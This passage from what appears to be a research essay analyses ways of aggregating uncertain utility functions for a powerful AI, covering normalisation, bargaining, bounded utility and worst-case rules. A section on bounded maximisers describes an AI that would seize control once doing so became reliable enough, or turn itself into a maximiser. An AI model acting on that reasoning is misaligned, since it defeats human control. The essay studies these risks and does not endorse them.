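This deals with the formal problem, but only by changing what "correct" means. If the process overlooks something people care about, a utility function that omits it is still correct by definition. The people living with the result would have the same grounds for complaint as before. Armstrong himself wrote two years later, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), that the Goodhart problem will always remain if some key variables are missing.

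A very large set of candidates also makes each one easier to sacrifice, because each gets less weight. The weights also depend on how the designers list the candidates. Suppose they divide the weight equally among one function that excludes software copies from "people" and three that include them, which differ only in how old a copy must be to count. Inclusion then gets 75% of the weight. If the designers had treated the minimum age as a detail of a single function, inclusion would have got 50%. There may be nothing in the person's mind that corresponds to either way of counting.

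Armstrong also replies that a function weighted below the threshold of one half can lose everything only if it is roughly linear in resources. If it instead falls steeply whenever a key value is missing, as a smooth minimum of several features does, the losses will probably be limited. He suggests that the best mixture of such functions looks like a smooth minimum of *all* the features, with different weights. Value fragility made it dangerous to omit a value, but here it would discourage the AI from giving up any value that might matter. His post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* develops the idea with 1,005 variables that people might care about.

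A smaller version shows where the protection ends. Suppose one value certainly matters and ten others might. There are ten candidate functions, one for each doubtful value, and each equals the amount of the certain value or of its doubtful value, whichever is lower. The AI divides a budget of 1 among the eleven values. If every candidate has a weight of 10%, the best plan is an equal split, and each candidate scores 1/11, or about 0.0909.

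Now suppose one candidate's weight drops from 10% to 9% and the other nine share the remaining 91% equally. If the AI spends nothing on that candidate's doubtful value, the ten remaining values get 0.1 each and the mixture scores 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.0910, slightly more than the 0.0909 from keeping everything. A change of one percentage point therefore takes the doubtful value from an equal share to nothing. No such change would make the AI drop the certain value, because every candidate would then score zero. Fragility thus protects what the candidates have in common much more than a value that only one of them includes.

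The result changes if the functions fall much further when a value is missing. If each candidate scored the loss of its doubtful value as −100, the AI would never give up one of these values to raise the others by a hundredth. But the mixture may include some functions that assign a catastrophic score to a loss and others that don't. How much that score counts against ordinary gains on the other functions then depends on how the designers scale them all.

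### Putting functions on one scale

Choosing a scale is another way of choosing weights. A reader of *When Goodharting is optimal* pointed out that multiplying one function by a constant has the same effect on the AI's decisions as changing how strongly the AI believes in it. If two functions have equal weights, multiplying one by ten makes the AI act as though the weights were 91% and 9%. Armstrong agreed, and he admits in his post that every standard normalisation method introduces small distortions. The person's preferences rarely determine which distortion to accept.

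**Min–max scaling** assigns 0 to the worst possible outcome and 1 to the best. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the distance between them as the amount of utility someone would give up to take control themselves instead of letting their nemesis, who wants the exact opposite, take it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to this method with an example about pleasure. Suppose pleasure runs from −100 for agony to 10 for bliss, with 0 as neutral. The full range is 110, so min–max scaling puts neutral at 100/110, or about 0.91, which leaves only about 0.09 of the scale for the difference between neutral and bliss.

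The choice of scale can change which future the AI chooses. A mixture might give half the weight to pleasure and half to preference satisfaction, which already runs from 0 to 1. If bliss scores 1 on the pleasure scale and neutral feelings score 0.91, a future with bliss and a preference satisfaction of 0.5 scores 0.750, while one with neutral feelings and 0.6 scores 0.755. The AI chooses the second, giving up all the bliss for a small gain in preference satisfaction. If the pleasure scale ran from neutral to bliss instead, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.30, and the AI would choose the first.

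Even if agony really is ten times as bad as bliss is good, that doesn't justify the min–max result. The ratio compares parts of the pleasure function with one another, and every scaling method preserves it. It doesn't imply that bliss should count for less against *other* values because agony is possible, especially when neither future contains any agony.

**Max–mean** scaling, the rule from Armstrong's interview, assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the average one. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* explains its appeal by imagining that every function starts from a random policy and gets an equal chance to move the outcome towards its own maximum. The post also says that "random policy" isn't well defined. Wentworth's example shows how much the scaling depends on the choice of policy. If the average outcome is neutral, the step from neutral to bliss covers a full unit. If the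 average is halfway between agony and bliss, at −45, the same step covers only 10/55, or 0.18.

Variance scaling stretches or shrinks each utility function so that all the functions have the same variance across the options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for it as a way to combine moral theories or different people's preferences. They judge methods by their "principle of equal say", that theories with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

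They reject min–max scaling using the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lies. Her utilitarianism ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Min–max scaling makes the absolutist theory's gap between lying and not lying as large as utilitarianism's entire range, so her 1% confidence is enough to forbid the lie, and even 0.000001% would be. Armstrong's way of writing a strict morality as a utility function has the same shape as Sophie's absolutist theory.

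The three methods can be compared using three utility functions over a hundred equally weighted outcomes. The first is a strict rule that gives 1 to half of the outcomes and 0 to the rest. The second gives −1 to one outcome, a rare disaster, and 0 to the rest. The third gives 1 to one outcome, a rare triumph, and 0 to the rest. The table shows the gap between each function's best and worst outcomes after scaling.

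| Function | Min–max | Max–mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rare disaster | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Rare triumph | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

Avoiding the rare disaster is worth as much as obeying the rule under min–max scaling, five times as much under variance scaling, and fifty times as much under max–mean scaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject max–mean scaling because it treats mirror-image functions, like the disaster and the triumph, so differently. A designer who fears catastrophe more than missed opportunity might welcome the difference, but should argue for it openly instead of getting it from a choice of units.

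They also give two formal arguments for variance scaling. The first treats each function as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are options. A function that scores every option the same has no influence on any decision, so they measure a function's influence by its distance to the nearest such function. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. The second argument borrows from voting theory. It starts from complete uncertainty about how the weights will be divided, and says that a tiny increase in any function's weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that function. They prove that only variance scaling achieves this.

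The authors say that both arguments depend on choices. The geometric argument leads instead to min–max scaling if distance means the largest single difference, and to a method based on the average distance from the median if distance means the sum of all differences. The voting argument leads to another method if influence means the chance of changing the decision, regardless of how much the change matters. The authors prefer variance because it follows from the form of each argument that they consider most natural.

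For a strong optimiser, the larger difficulty is deciding what counts as an option. Variance depends on how many outcomes there are of each kind. Suppose we list the rare disaster as fifty outcomes that differ only in the colour of a distant star. The disaster now makes up about a third of the list, and the gap it creates after variance scaling shrinks from 10 to about 2. Min–max scaling isn't affected, because the best and worst scores stay the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rely on the decision-maker's most basic prior beliefs about which options could arise, and leave open whether anything constrains those beliefs. They also show that applying any of these methods separately to each decision can produce circular choices, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Armstrong wanted a utility function partly to remove such circles.

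Even for a single person, giving every preference equal influence may not be the right aim. A preference against torture should count for more than a preference for blue curtains. If normalisation first gives them equal influence, the weights have to correct this, and people's reports of how strongly they feel may not be precise enough to set those weights.

### Dividing influence instead of adding scores

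Other methods avoid adding the functions together. The simplest is to divide the matter and energy among the candidates in proportion to their weights, and have the AI use each share to maximise that candidate alone. This doesn't require a common scale, and a function with a weight of 10% keeps a tenth of the resources, however much the others would gain from them.

Splitting assumes that somebody can say what the resources are and who starts with them. It also assumes that what happens in one share doesn't matter to the others. That holds for a function that only counts paperclips, since staples made in another share don't change the count. But someone opposed to the willing slaves from Armstrong's interview would still object even if those slaves lived in the other half of the galaxy. Some decisions also can't be split, such as which laws a single city should have.

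Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, allows the candidates to trade. It picks the outcome with the highest value of

(u1 − d1)^p1 × (u2 − d2)^p2 × ...

considering only outcomes where no function falls below its starting point d, which is what it would get if the bargaining failed. Multiplying a function by a thousand makes no difference, because it multiplies the result for every outcome by the same factor. Demski mentions a weighted product as an alternative to averaging, which amounts to the same rule with every starting point at zero. If one function scores zero, so does the whole product, and the AI therefore never sacrifices a function completely while it can avoid doing so. In the example with ten doubtful values, the candidate with a weight of 9% would keep 9% of the budget instead of losing everything.

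The table applies these rules to paperclips and staples with weights of 51% and 49%. Each pair of figures gives the number of paperclips and the number of staples, each as a share of the most the universe could hold. A stapleclip counts as both.

| Rule | A stapleclip takes 1.5 units of matter | A stapleclip takes 2.5 units of matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67% and 67% | 100% and 0% |
| Split resources, no trade | 51% and 49% | 51% and 49% |
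| Nash bargaining from zero | 67% and 67% | 51% and 49% |

Bargaining does as well as the better of the other two in each column, but its result depends on the starting points. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* notes that averaging by multiplication works for any non-negative utility function, so someone has to decide where zero is. With equal weights and a budget of 1, two linear functions that both start from zero get half each. If one starts with half the budget, it ends up with three quarters.

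Designers could use the present as the starting point for bargaining. This works better than a weighted sum when two functions are exact opposites. Bargaining leaves things as they are, because no change improves both, while a weighted sum flips from one extreme to the other as the weights pass 50%. But starting from the present also protects whatever happens to exist. If one candidate gives weight to farm animals and another gives weight only to cheap meat, any change to farms that makes meat more expensive must include compensation for the second. Starting from extinction would remove this protection, but an outcome only slightly better than extinction would then count as a gain under every function.

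The philosopher Nick Bostrom's moral parliament is less formal. Each candidate gets delegates in proportion to its weight, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They can trade votes, so the delegates for a function with 10% of the seats might support the others on nine questions in return for getting their way on the one that matters most to them. Each delegate compares outcomes only by its own function, so the method doesn't need a common scale.

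Under simple majority rule, however, a bloc with 51% of the seats has no reason to trade with anyone. The delegates could instead bargain as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so that even a small bloc has something to offer. The designers must still choose the voting rule, the list of questions and the number of seats. If they list three versions of the view that software copies are people and one of the view that they aren't, and give each version the same number of delegates, the delegates for the first view can win every vote on the matter without persuading anyone else.

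## Bounded utility and diminishing returns

An AI that maximises a mixture of values may abandon one completely because more of another keeps adding to the score. Designers can try to prevent this with a ceiling on utility, so that the AI eventually has little left to gain. They can put the ceiling on the finished utility function, or put a separate ceiling on each value before adding the values together. People often confuse the two, but only the separate ceilings change which future the AI picks when it can bring about any of them with certainty.

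### A ceiling on the whole function

Suppose the designers replace the mixture U with 1 − exp(−U/k). The new function never quite reaches 1, and k determines how soon it levels off. It rises whenever U rises, so it ranks futures in the same order as U. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) includes a short proof that any strictly increasing transformation keeps preferences in the same order. So an AI with linear returns that gave the whole budget to preference satisfaction at q = 51% and nothing at q = 49% would still do so after the replacement.

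The ceiling does change choices under risk. Suppose one future certainly scores 10, and a gamble gives an even chance of 30 or 0. The gamble is better by U because it averages 15. With the ceiling and k = 10, the certain future scores 0.63 and the gamble averages 0.48, so the AI takes the certain future.

A hard ceiling makes the tie-breaking problem worse because it counts every score above some limit as equal to the limit, so all futures that score above it are tied.

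Experiments with reward models might seem to contradict this. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small language model against a reward model, with and without a ceiling on the reward. Their preferred version subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On a standard benchmark, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 70.8% of comparisons, compared with 0.1% for the model trained without the ceiling.

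The ceiling helps here because reinforcement learning changes a model gradually, in proportion to the size of the rewards, and large rewards make training unstable. Best-of-n selection would pick the same answer with or without the curve. The shape of the curve also mattered, since a version with the same ceiling but a slow start and an abrupt levelling-off led to reward hacking later in training. Fu and colleagues say that how quickly the reward should rise and level off "remains an open question".

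### A ceiling on each value

Now suppose an AI divides a budget R between preference satisfaction, with a weight of 5%, and pleasure, with a weight of 95%. Spending x on either value satisfies it to the degree

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

so a value is 63% satisfied when x = k and over 99% satisfied when x = 5k. If preferences get x and pleasure gets y, one more unit adds (0.05/k)·exp(−x/k) when spent on preferences and (0.95/k)·exp(−y/k) when spent on pleasure. At the best split these are equal, which gives

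y − x = k·ln(0.95/0.05) = k·ln 19 ≈ 2.94k.

Pleasure therefore gets 2.94k more than preferences if the budget is at least 2.94k, and gets the whole budget if it is smaller. The last column below gives the regret of someone who would have chosen the opposite weights, on a scale where 1 is the ceiling.

| k | Budget R | Spent on preferences | Preferences satisfied | Pleasure satisfied | Regret with opposite weights |
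|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 48.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.5 | 97% | 99.8% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 86% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 63% | 0.57 |

Here the weights fix only the difference between the two amounts, not each value's share of the budget as they do with logarithmic returns. That difference becomes trivial relative to the budget as the budget grows. Even a value with a weight of one in a million gets 43k from a budget of 100k, because the difference is only 13.8k.

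Bounded utility is the best case for Armstrong's hope. If resources far exceed the point where values level off, nearly any weights produce a future that satisfies both values almost completely. With weights of 5% and 95%, the value weighted at 5% is 99% satisfied once the budget reaches about 12k.

A synthesis has many more than two values, though, and they share the same budget. With a thousand equally weighted values and k = 1, a budget of 100 gives each value 0.1, which satisfies it by less than 10%. If one of those values had a weight 10% lower than the rest, it would get nothing. The weights therefore matter again when a budget that is ample for two values is divided among a thousand.

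Ceilings also don't help much when values are directly opposed. In the discussion of his post on when Goodhart effects are optimal, Armstrong accepts that diminishing returns soften competition for resources but can't resolve such conflicts.

### Where the arbitrary choice goes

The designers now have to choose k. In the table, when k changes from 1 to 100 with a budget of 100, preferences go from being completely satisfied to getting nothing, although the weights stay the same. Few people could say how much friendship or art would be nearly enough for a civilisation with a galaxy at its disposal, so their preferences probably don't determine k.

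Different values may also level off at different points. A reader of Armstrong's post worried that if designers average over candidates, those whose returns diminish slowly will dominate. Armstrong replied that the designers should renormalise them. Suppose the budget is 100 units and two values have equal weights, but one levels off quickly (k = 1) and the other slowly (k = 100). If both have the same ceiling, the quick value gets 5.5 units and is 99.6% satisfied, while the slow one gets the rest and is 61% satisfied. If the designers instead rescale the values so that the first unit spent on each is equally valuable, the quick value gets 1 unit and both are 63% satisfied.

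Renormalising both values to a common ceiling therefore protects the one that saturates quickly and takes little from the slower one, which gets most of the budget either way. But this is again a choice of scale, and someone who thinks the first unit of each is equally valuable has a reason to reject it.

Asking people what would be enough may not settle k either. *Defining a limited satisficer* discusses agents that aim for "good enough" instead of the best, and notes that people generally base that threshold on facts such as how easy the goal is. If so, people who learn that an AI can reach other galaxies may raise their idea of enough. If k then grows in proportion to the budget R, R never becomes large compared with k, and the weights keep the same influence however rich the civilisation gets.

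Expensive values are also at risk, even with diminishing returns. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes a model with 1,005 variables, in which an AI has a budget of 1,000 and gets diminishing returns on each variable. Some variables cost 40 times as much as the others to raise to the same level. When utility is an average of the variables that people care about, the AI leaves the expensive ones barely above zero, although people may well care about them. It invests in them properly only when Armstrong replaces the average with a minimum and there are enough expensive variables that people almost certainly care about at least one.

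### What a bounded maximiser does with the rest

An AI that had nearly satisfied every value would keep optimising, because it maximises *expected* utility and is never completely sure that it has succeeded. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9999% adds about 0.01 to expected utility. With a budget of 100 and k = 1, the last unit spent on pleasure adds far less, under 10⁻²². The AI would therefore put most of its budget into sensors, backups and defences, as long as they reduced its doubt even slightly.

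*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an early post by Armstrong, gives the example of an AI with bounded utility that makes a certain number of paperclips and then obsessively counts them. Counting to reduce doubt is harmless in itself, but people are also a source of doubt, because they might interfere with the paperclips or change their minds about wanting them.

A commenter on the post suggested, as a partial defence, that an AI with modest aims might avoid taking over the world because the attempt could provoke opposition and fail. Suppose a bounded AI has a 99% chance of success if it cooperates and a 95% chance if it seizes control. It cooperates, whereas an AI with linear utility might seize control for a million times the resources. But the bounded AI cooperates only while seizing control is riskier. If it becomes powerful enough to have a 99.9999% chance of success by seizing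 control, it also has a reason to do that.

One could cap expected utility instead of utility. In Armstrong's example, an AI with a target of nine expected paperclips meets it once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it has no need to recount them. However, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips also has an expected value of ten, so the AI could accept that gamble and almost certainly produce nothing. It is indifferent among all plans that meet the target, however drastic, and needs another rule to choose among them.

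Such an AI might even have a reason to remove its own cap. Another commenter imagines a game show in which a contestant, whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she will be offered ten if she refuses. She knows that she would accept nine, so her expected total is 8.5 and she misses her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser first, her expected total is nine.

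### Timid and reckless choices

A ceiling on utility also has drawbacks in how it treats risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with 99.9% probability. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

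Beckstead and Thomas's "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values" proves that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It can be **reckless**, and give up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently enormous one. It can be **timid**, and sometimes refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. Or it can violate transitivity, ranking A above B and B above C, but not A above C. Maximising expected utility is reckless if the utility function has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

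The table applies u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k) to the devil's offers, with k set to 100 years.

| Swaps | Years of life | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.996 |

The person stops after three swaps and would not accept another 0.1% of risk for any number of extra years. With k set to a million years, they would stop after seven. The choice of k therefore determines how much risk an AI accepts on people's behalf, as well as how values level off.

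Beckstead and Thomas give several cases where timidity looks wrong. One compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years and tails an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years.

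Another case is a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that its past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, a policy that modestly helps everyone alive adds almost no utility, because utility is already near its ceiling. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could therefore be better. As with the AI that counts its paperclips, the ceiling shifts priority to unlikely situations where things have gone wrong.

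Like Moorhouse and MacAskill's universe-wide ceiling, the example also makes the value of helping people here depend on how well others have fared elsewhere, which nobody can now affect. Beckstead and Thomas think it implausible that relieving extreme poverty would matter little because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) discusses this as one of two recent arguments for a view much like recklessness.

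A limit on how *bad* an outcome can score seems worse still. Suppose the badness of x deaths is 1 − exp(−x/k), with k at 100,000. A certain million deaths then scores 0.99995, while a 99.9% chance of a trillion deaths, with no deaths otherwise, scores 0.999. The AI would choose the gamble, because the 0.1% chance of avoiding all deaths outweighs the additional deaths.

Defenders of bounded utility can answer that unbounded utility also has absurd consequences. The St Petersburg gamble gives a half chance of 2 units of utility, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so an agent maximising unbounded utility prefers the gamble to every payoff the gamble could actually produce. Such an agent also tends to become obsessed with infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources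 on researching infinite value. It grows more and more confident that the research will fail, but never becomes certain.

They regard all three options as deeply unpalatable. Recklessness about benefits seems the more dangerous fault in a powerful AI, because it might gamble away a future that nearly everyone would welcome. The deaths example suggests that designers shouldn't simply apply the same ceiling to harms. But without a limit on harms, the AI would accept a great deal of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more.

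### People whose values keep growing

Some people don't think value levels off. Beckstead and Thomas note that, on the most natural form of utilitarianism, improving n lives is n times as good as improving one. If k is one galaxy of flourishing lives, the tenth galaxy adds about one eight-thousandth as much utility as the first. If someone thinks the people in the tenth galaxy matter just as much, the ceiling misstates their values rather than just settling a question they left open.

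Designers could leave this person's values linear and cap the others. Suppose a capped value with k = 1 has a weight of 99%, while a linear value has a weight of 1% and gains one point per unit. If outcomes are certain, both sides do well with a budget of 100, because the capped value gets 4.6 units, which satisfies it to 99%, and the linear value gets the other 95.4.

Under risk, the linear value dominates the AI's choice. The mixture gives that split a score of about 1.9. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units for the linear value, and nothing otherwise, scores 10, so the AI takes it and almost certainly loses everything. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about uncertainty between moral theories. Under standard assumptions, the combined utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, so if one is reckless, the sum is too. A ceiling therefore doesn't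 prevent recklessness unless it applies to every value, and then it overrides the people whose values are linear.

Armstrong argues that most people's values are not linear, and that our fear of Goodhart outcomes is evidence of this. If our values were linear, he says, we would have nothing to fear once his other conditions held. We are afraid because we know that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun isn't as good as an ideal one. He expects that if two small changes to a world cancel out in value, making both a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse.

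The friendship example is good evidence that the values within a life or a society need to be in balance. It is weaker evidence about how value grows with the *number* of lives. Someone can insist on both fun and friendship in every society and still think that two such societies are twice as good as one. The argument also doesn't establish that value has a ceiling. Logarithmic returns fit the example too, and under them the weights keep their influence however rich the AI becomes.

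## Cautious rules: worst-case choice and limited optimisation

A ceiling on each value protects that value only while resources are plentiful. A more direct safeguard is to have the AI look for a plan that is tolerable under every admissible utility function. The simplest rule of this kind is to take each plan's lowest score across these functions and pick the plan for which that score is highest.

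### Judging a plan by its lowest score

Suppose an AI has three plans and three admissible functions. Plan A fills the world with flourishing software copies. The first two functions count the copies as people and score the plan at 1, while the third doesn't and scores it at 0. Plans B and C are less ambitious.

| Plan | Scores by the three functions | Average | Lowest score | Lowest after adding a fourth function | Lowest after adding 0.3 to the third function |
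|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | **0.67** | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | **0.3** | **0.6** |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.1 | 0.55 |

With three functions, plan A has the highest average score and plan C has the highest minimum. The designers then add a fourth function, which scores A at 0.9, B at 0.3 and C at 0.1. A still has the highest average, but B now has the highest minimum. The new function strongly favours A, but adding it doesn't help A under the minimum rule because A's lowest score is still 0.

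In the last column, the designers keep the original three functions but add 0.3 to every score from the third. This doesn't change how the third function compares the options, and the average still picks A. The minimum now picks B, because it compares scores directly across functions. Normalisation therefore has to fix each function's zero point as well as its units.

A designer could avoid depending on the zero point by having the AI minimise the largest regret instead. With the original three functions, the largest regrets are 0.55 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.45 for C, so the AI picks B, and adding a constant to a function doesn't change that. But if the fourth function is included, the AI picks A. The choice can also depend on plans that the AI rejects. If a fourth plan were available that scored 0, 0 and 1 on the original three functions, the regrets under the third function would be 1 for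 A and 0.5 for B, and the AI would switch from B to C.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic about cautious combinations. In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, he says that people who haven't worked out how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth have no defined answer, but that most of their possible answers lead neither to a world without art nor to one without people. He suggests, for example, adding the logarithms of the scores, which picks B from the original table. He calls such methods a placeholder and accepts that they fail when functions directly oppose each other.

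Filan had asked about two functions that extend a wish for a high bank balance. One always ranks a high balance above a low one, and the other reverses that ranking once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that designers should ignore a reversal unless there is some hint of it in the person's preferences or behaviour. That seems right, but the worst-case rule then depends on someone excluding the strange functions first, because under a strict minimum a single one can determine the choice.

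### A softer minimum

A smooth minimum is less strict, because the other scores still count. One standard formula for n scores is

S = −(1/k)·ln[(e^(−k·u1) + e^(−k·u2) + ... + e^(−k·un))/n]

where k sets the sharpness. A low score makes its term large, so low scores have the most influence. If k is close to zero, S is close to the average, and as k grows, S approaches the minimum. A small gain for one function counts e^(k·d) times as much as the same gain for a function that scores d higher. With k = 10 and a gap of 0.1, that is 2.7 times as much.

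| Sharpness k | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.61** | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | **0.57** | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.11 | **0.55** | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.54 | **0.55** |

The AI picks A if k is below about 0.85, C if k is above about 14, and B in between. At k = 10, B leads C by only 0.005. Someone has to choose k, and few people have a preference about it.

Armstrong has used a slightly different formula, a weighted average in which each score u gets a weight proportional to e^(−u). When scores are far apart, raising the higher one lowers this average. Scores of 0 and 1 combine to 0.27, but scores of 0 and 3 combine to only 0.14, because the higher score loses weight faster than it grows. An AI maximising this average would therefore keep a high-scoring value from scoring higher. The formula above doesn't have this problem.

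Armstrong uses a smooth minimum because, as he told Wei Dai, people mind losses more than they welcome gains. He would happily put all his effort into reducing existential risk or poverty, whichever did more good at the margin. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would complain if he had to give up either one entirely. *A theory of human values* adds that people would find a much shorter lifespan, a totalitarian takeover or total poverty very bad, even if gains in other areas made up for it. One reader said this wasn't true of them, and Armstrong replied that they might not be typical.

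He bases the zero point on the person's idea of the status quo. Raising a preference's zero point makes that preference matter less, as in the table of plans. When someone disowns a preference that is part of their identity, he suggests raising its zero point instead of deleting it. Where people already trade one value against another, *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends copying how they do it, much as economists plot how many potatoes someone would accept for a bunch of grapes. This could settle k in familiar cases, but not for the person torn over Notre-Dame, who has no exchange rate to copy.

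The reader who disagreed about losses also worried that caution might waste the future. If a moral theory such as the view that only total pleasure matters is true, a compromise that devotes only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it would be a terrible outcome. Armstrong thinks such a theory is very unlikely to be true. He says he would still accept some extra assumptions of this kind because he expects them only to move the result from one adequate outcome to another, though someone who believed the theory would probably not call the compromise adequate.

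### Armstrong's argument for averaging

Armstrong later argued against the strict minimum in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He says that anyone who prefers a minimum to an average should have a reason, and that they can build this reason into the average. For example, if they fear that the AI will sacrifice something essential, they can work out how bad that would be and include functions that fall steeply when it happens. The AI can then weigh that danger against other gains.

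His model has three groups of variables. Some are simply valuable, and the AI adds them up. Others may be necessary, like the existence of conscious minds, and if a truly necessary one becomes negative, the sum becomes zero. The third group contains possible disasters, such as suffering, whose harm grows exponentially. The AI knows which group each variable belongs to, but not which variables in each group matter.

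Suppose one of ten variables is necessary, but it isn't known which. If one of the ten becomes negative, a tenth of the candidate functions give the sum no value, so the average falls by 10%. An AI that maximises the average would accept this for a rise of more than a ninth in the valuable variables, while one that maximises the minimum would never accept it. That refusal may look wise with ten variables, but the second AI would also refuse to risk any variable in Armstrong's extreme case, where only one of a trillion trillion matters.

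The minimum does even worse if one of these variables is already negative. The same post points out that the AI would then give up nearly everything valuable for a tiny chance of making that variable positive again.

One commenter defended the minimum with an example about landmines. If an opponent has a few mines and wants a vehicle to hit one, the driver should plan for the worst arrangement, because the opponent will choose it. The same reasoning might apply if a company lobbies the designers over an open question, but it is less relevant to choices that nobody is trying to exploit.

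Armstrong also finds that some mistakes in setting up the average matter much more than others. A wrong estimate of how many variables are necessary only rescales parts of the utility function, which usually has a small effect. But treating a necessary variable as merely valuable can lose everything, because the AI may trade away all of that variable. This fits the earlier contrast between changing a weight and leaving out a value.

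His case for averaging is weaker when the choice is arbitrary. In his model, there is a fact about which of the ten variables is necessary, so 10% is a probability. If nothing in the person's mind settles the question, 10% is only a weight that somebody picked, and averaging is not based on any knowledge of trade-offs. But taking the minimum isn't neutral either, since it in effect gives all the weight to whichever function scores lowest.

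### A penalty for ambiguous worlds

Armstrong's other safeguard is to keep the AI away from worlds in which people's concepts no longer apply clearly. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* proposes an automatic penalty for any situation where the ideas that usually accompany a strong preference no longer occur together. By "distant" he means morally unfamiliar, so ancient China is more distant from us than *Star Wars*.

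Two examples are the willing slaves from Armstrong's interview and Douglas Adams's cow, bred to want people to eat it. Once such beings exist, freeing slaves who don't want freedom is pointless, and eating an unwilling animal instead would be no improvement. It is less clear whether anyone should create them. Armstrong thinks that by default no one should, and would prefer unconscious robots and vat-grown meat.

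*Models of preferences in distant situations* applies the same reasoning to "lossy" uploads, digital copies that resemble the original people but aren't identical to them. The AI should notice that human flourishing may have disappeared entirely and avoid that world, instead of working out whether human preferences apply to the copies.

The penalty may not reflect any preference the person has. Armstrong acknowledges that it overrides people's preferences to some extent and favours the status quo, but he thinks this bias is justified. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty. For instance, older ideas about sexuality have broken down, and many people would, on reflection, be content with the result. A reader worried that the bias might permit only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong replied that the penalty protects people's present values, and that an AI acting on those values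 could still trade one off against another.

Another reader thought that the penalty followed from how optimisation works. If an AI badly overestimates the value of some strange world, it will create that world, but if it underestimates one, it only misses an opportunity. So it should guess low when in doubt. Four years later, Armstrong said he agreed.

The earlier model of familiar and unfamiliar outcomes shows how low the guess should be. For unfamiliar outcomes, the arbitrary part had a standard deviation of 3 and the shared part had one of 1, so an outcome that scores 10 has an expected shared part of only 1, and the AI should mark that score down by 90%. A fixed penalty of 2 would leave a score of 8, which is probably still far above the score of any familiar outcome. Armstrong's agenda calls for only a slight penalty, which may be too small for a strong optimiser.

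This calculation treats the arbitrary part as an error, which is appropriate if strange worlds are hard to evaluate. But if the person's values don't extend to such worlds, marking those worlds down means preferring outcomes that the admissible functions agree about. Many people would probably endorse that preference, but someone who longs for a radically different future may not.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

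*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a worst-case rule with a formal guarantee. The agent considers many models of how the world works and gives each a probability. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. With β at 95%, it ignores only the least probable models, which together have at most 5% of the probability.

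An agent this pessimistic would avoid trying anything new, so it can also defer to a mentor, such as a trusted human. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent's own best plan would, and it always defers when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

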